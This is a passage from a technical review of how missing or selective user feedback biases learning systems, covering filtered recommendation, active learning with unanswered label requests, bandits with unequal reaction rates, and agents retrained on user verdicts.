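Under filtered display, the boundary moved more when the user responded more often. The shift at a response probability of 0.01 was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the learner added only about two labels to its initial 200.

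An idealised calculation shows why more responses can make the learner worse. Suppose the filter always shows the item it rates highest, never repeats one, and has 500 good items to choose from. The 200 items it shows are then all good, and on average they lie almost one standard deviation further from the bad items than a typical good item does. If the user labels all 200, the learner's estimate of where good items lie becomes narrower and moves away from the bad items, and the boundary moves in the same direction. The share of good items misclassified as bad rises from 2.3% to 4.1%. It rises to 3.2% if the user labels half of the 200, and barely changes if the user labels two. Responses here do not depend on quality, so the labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) among the items shown. A lower response rate therefore slows the feedback loop but does not change its direction.

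The paper's effect size is uncertain. For apparently the same condition, with filtered display, a balanced start and every item labelled, the text gives 1.96 instead of 3.09. Sun and colleagues say that they divide by the standard deviation of the combined samples. If that means pooling all the values, the ratio can't exceed 2, so the 3.09 must come from a different calculation. Effect sizes also don't show how many items are involved. The blind spot, here the good items with a predicted chance below 0.5, contained about 7 of 200 at the start. The paper's summary gives 4% under filtering, or 8 of 200. If both figures describe the same items, the increase was statistically clear but very small.

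### Why a preference for labelling good items had little effect

In another set of runs, the simulated user was ten times as likely to label an item when it was good as when it was bad (a response ratio κ of 0.1). Under random display, the learner predicted more good items than it did with equal response rates (effect size 1.28). Sun and colleagues report no significant difference under filtering or active learning, though the filtering result was borderline, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.07 on their two tests.

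Their explanation is that a filter already favours good items. The share of positive ratings is q / (q + κ(1 − q)). Under random display, half the items are good, and a κ of 0.1 raises the good share of the labels from 50% to 91%. Naive Bayes learns how common each class is from its labels, so it starts to classify doubtful items as good. If 90% of the items a filter shows are good, the same κ raises the share only from 90% to 99%.

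For active learning, the paper's only explanation is that the method already prefers items near the boundary. This is less convincing, because users would also label more of the good items there. Active learning may also partly correct itself. If the boundary moves too far into the bad cloud, the method selects its next items from there, and most of the labels they receive are "bad".

Sun and colleagues tested only users who prefer to praise, so their null result for filtering may not apply to users who prefer to complain. If 90% of the items shown are good and dissatisfied users are five times as likely to respond (κ = 5), only 64% of the labels are good. Filtering reduces the bias from users who prefer to praise, but it makes the labels from users who prefer to complain less representative. Sun and colleagues also set the response probabilities by hand instead of deriving them from the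 utilities in Luce's rule, so their simulations don't test that part of the theory.

Their experiments with real data do not model silence. They took film ratings from the MovieLens website, began with one user who had rated more than 2,000 films, counted ratings above 3 out of 5 as good, and described each film by its genres. The simulated loop received this user's real rating for every film it showed. As before, filtering moved the boundary, and 75% of the good films in the test set ended up in the blind spot. Seven other users gave similar results. Random display also moved the boundary for all seven, up for some and down for others, whereas filtering always reduced the number of films predicted to be good. Everyone in the data had chosen which films to rate, so the results don't cover films they watched but did not rate.

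### Asking for labels that may not come

Active learning usually assumes that every request for a label gets an answer. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of unanswered requests. The model has fewer labels to learn from (the volume effect), and the labels it does get come from an unrepresentative set of items (the imbalance effect). The imbalance can reinforce itself, because the model is least certain about the items that nobody labels and so keeps requesting labels for them.

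In one set of simulations, 30% of requests received an answer. When the missing answers were spread evenly, the models learned more slowly. When they were concentrated in one region of the data, where only one request in a thousand was answered, the models often stopped improving, and some got worse as they collected more labels.

The correction multiplies the value of a label by the estimated chance of getting it. Suppose one item has an information value of 0.9 and a 2% chance of an answer, and another has a value of 0.3 and a 40% chance. The first scores 0.018 and the second 0.12, so the method selects the second for labeling. It uses an optimistic estimate of the chance, the 95th percentile of its predictions, to avoid ruling out items too early.

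The correction helped in most of the simulations but made things worse in one, where the items formed a sideways U. The boundary that best fitted the responsive region misclassified much of the rest, and the correction kept the model in that region for longer. Robinson and colleagues also replayed 12.3 million records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao to predict which clicks lead to purchases. A user who did not click gave no label. The correction improved the model's accuracy by up to 10%, with smaller gains when the chance of a click was poorly estimated.

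Robinson and colleagues do not address labels that are missing not at random (MNAR), because any correction would depend on how the unseen causes relate to the observed data. Their method would not help in the running example. Users respond to 5.2% of answers in topic A and 3.6% in topic B, so the method would send more requests to topic A, where more answers are bad. Within each topic, the labels would still overrepresent dissatisfied users.

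Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, use silence as evidence. If annotators tend to decline ambiguous cases, a refusal helps to locate the boundary between two classes. The value of a request then includes both the expected information in the label and the information in whether the annotator answers. The labels are missing at random (MAR) but not ignorable, because the same parameters govern the classes and the responses. The method assumes that, given the features, the chance of an answer does not depend on the true class, so it too excludes MNAR labels.

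The test used consumer complaints that human workers had sorted into categories or declined to sort, keeping each worker's real refusals but replacing their answers with the correct labels. The method made fewer errors than one that only discounted requests by their chance of an answer, though only at the two largest budgets. At the smallest budget, simply asking about the most uncertain cases worked better.

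### Bandits with unequal feedback

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, such as which video to show, and learns from the result. Its regret is how much it loses compared with always choosing the best option. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) give each option i its own probability fᵢ of producing a reaction. People may react more often to a controversial video than to an educational one that they like equally well.

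Dai and colleagues show that algorithms with low regret can differ greatly in how often they show such options while learning. One of their algorithms repeats an option until it gets a reaction. An educational video with a 2% reaction rate needs 50 showings on average for each reaction, and a controversial one with a 20% rate needs 5, so the educational video appears more often. A second algorithm shows every option it tries for the same number of rounds, whatever its reaction rate. A third shows options with higher reaction rates for longer, so the controversial video appears more often.

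In simulations with 100 options and 1,000 rounds, three algorithms tended to show options with high reaction rates slightly less often (average correlations between −0.23 and −0.33). These options still collected more reactions in total (average correlations between 0.43 and 0.74). Dai and colleagues point out that creators who compete for reactions would then have a reason to make more inflammatory content.

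The reaction rate in this model differs between options but does not depend on whether the user liked the one they saw, so averages of the reactions are unbiased. They would be biased in the running example, where an algorithm that repeated a chatbot's answers until someone rated one would get a negative rating 68% of the time, although 70% of the answers are good.

In *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, Han (2026) lets the time until a report arrives depend on the outcome, and some reports never arrive. The main algorithm counts every missing report as a success, so unreported successes do no harm. When outcomes are either good or bad, this amounts to ranking options by how rarely they draw complaints, with an allowance for uncertainty. Han proves that regret stays low if each inferior option's share of unreported failures is sufficiently smaller than its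 gap to the best option.

That condition is hard to meet with user feedback. In the running example, 27% of all answers are bad and draw no complaint. With this chatbot as the inferior option, the guarantee would apply only if the best alternative pleased more than 97% of users.

Han also proves that some problems of this kind are unsolvable. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each get good reports from 40% of users, bad reports from 50% and nothing from 10%. In one world, version A's silent users are all satisfied and version B's are all dissatisfied; in another, the reverse is true. The better version satisfies 10 percentage points more users in each world, but the logs look the same in both. In at least one of the worlds, any algorithm will therefore give on average at least 5 fewer good answers per 100 than the better version would, however long it runs.

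### Recent work with silence inside the loop

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) withholds feedback on a randomly chosen half of the tasks, so the labels are missing completely at random. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates users who pick from a recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves. This resembles the mixture of filtered and random display, but it models what users consume, not whether they label it.

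*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) allows MNAR outcomes. It uses logged data, without running a live loop, to estimate how well a new way of making a series of decisions would have worked, for example when a hospital did not record every patient's result. It assumes that once the current state, the decision and the outcome are known, whether the outcome was recorded has no bearing on what happens later. A later state that is related to the outcome could then serve as a shadow variable.

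Kongsilp ran the loop longest, continuing the nightly retraining described earlier for up to a year. In the first experiments, the simulated shoppers gave no feedback a fifth of the time, regardless of the outcome. In later ones, their reactions, including moving on without responding, depended on whether the purchase had succeeded. An agent that learned from the true outcomes raised its score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed near that level.

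When the system learned only from clear verdicts, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Discarding ambiguous reactions kept their lessons mostly correct but left too few to keep learning from. Across 97 two-week runs, final scores tended to be lower when failed attempts made up a larger share of the lessons (correlation −0.81).

None of these studies ran its loop with real people deciding whether to respond. The tests on Taobao records and consumer complaints used choices people had made before the algorithm existed, so those people could not react to what it selected. Google's live experiment with satisfaction surveys, described earlier, did reach real users, but it compared two recommenders, and the reported results don't show how selective responses built up over successive rounds of training.
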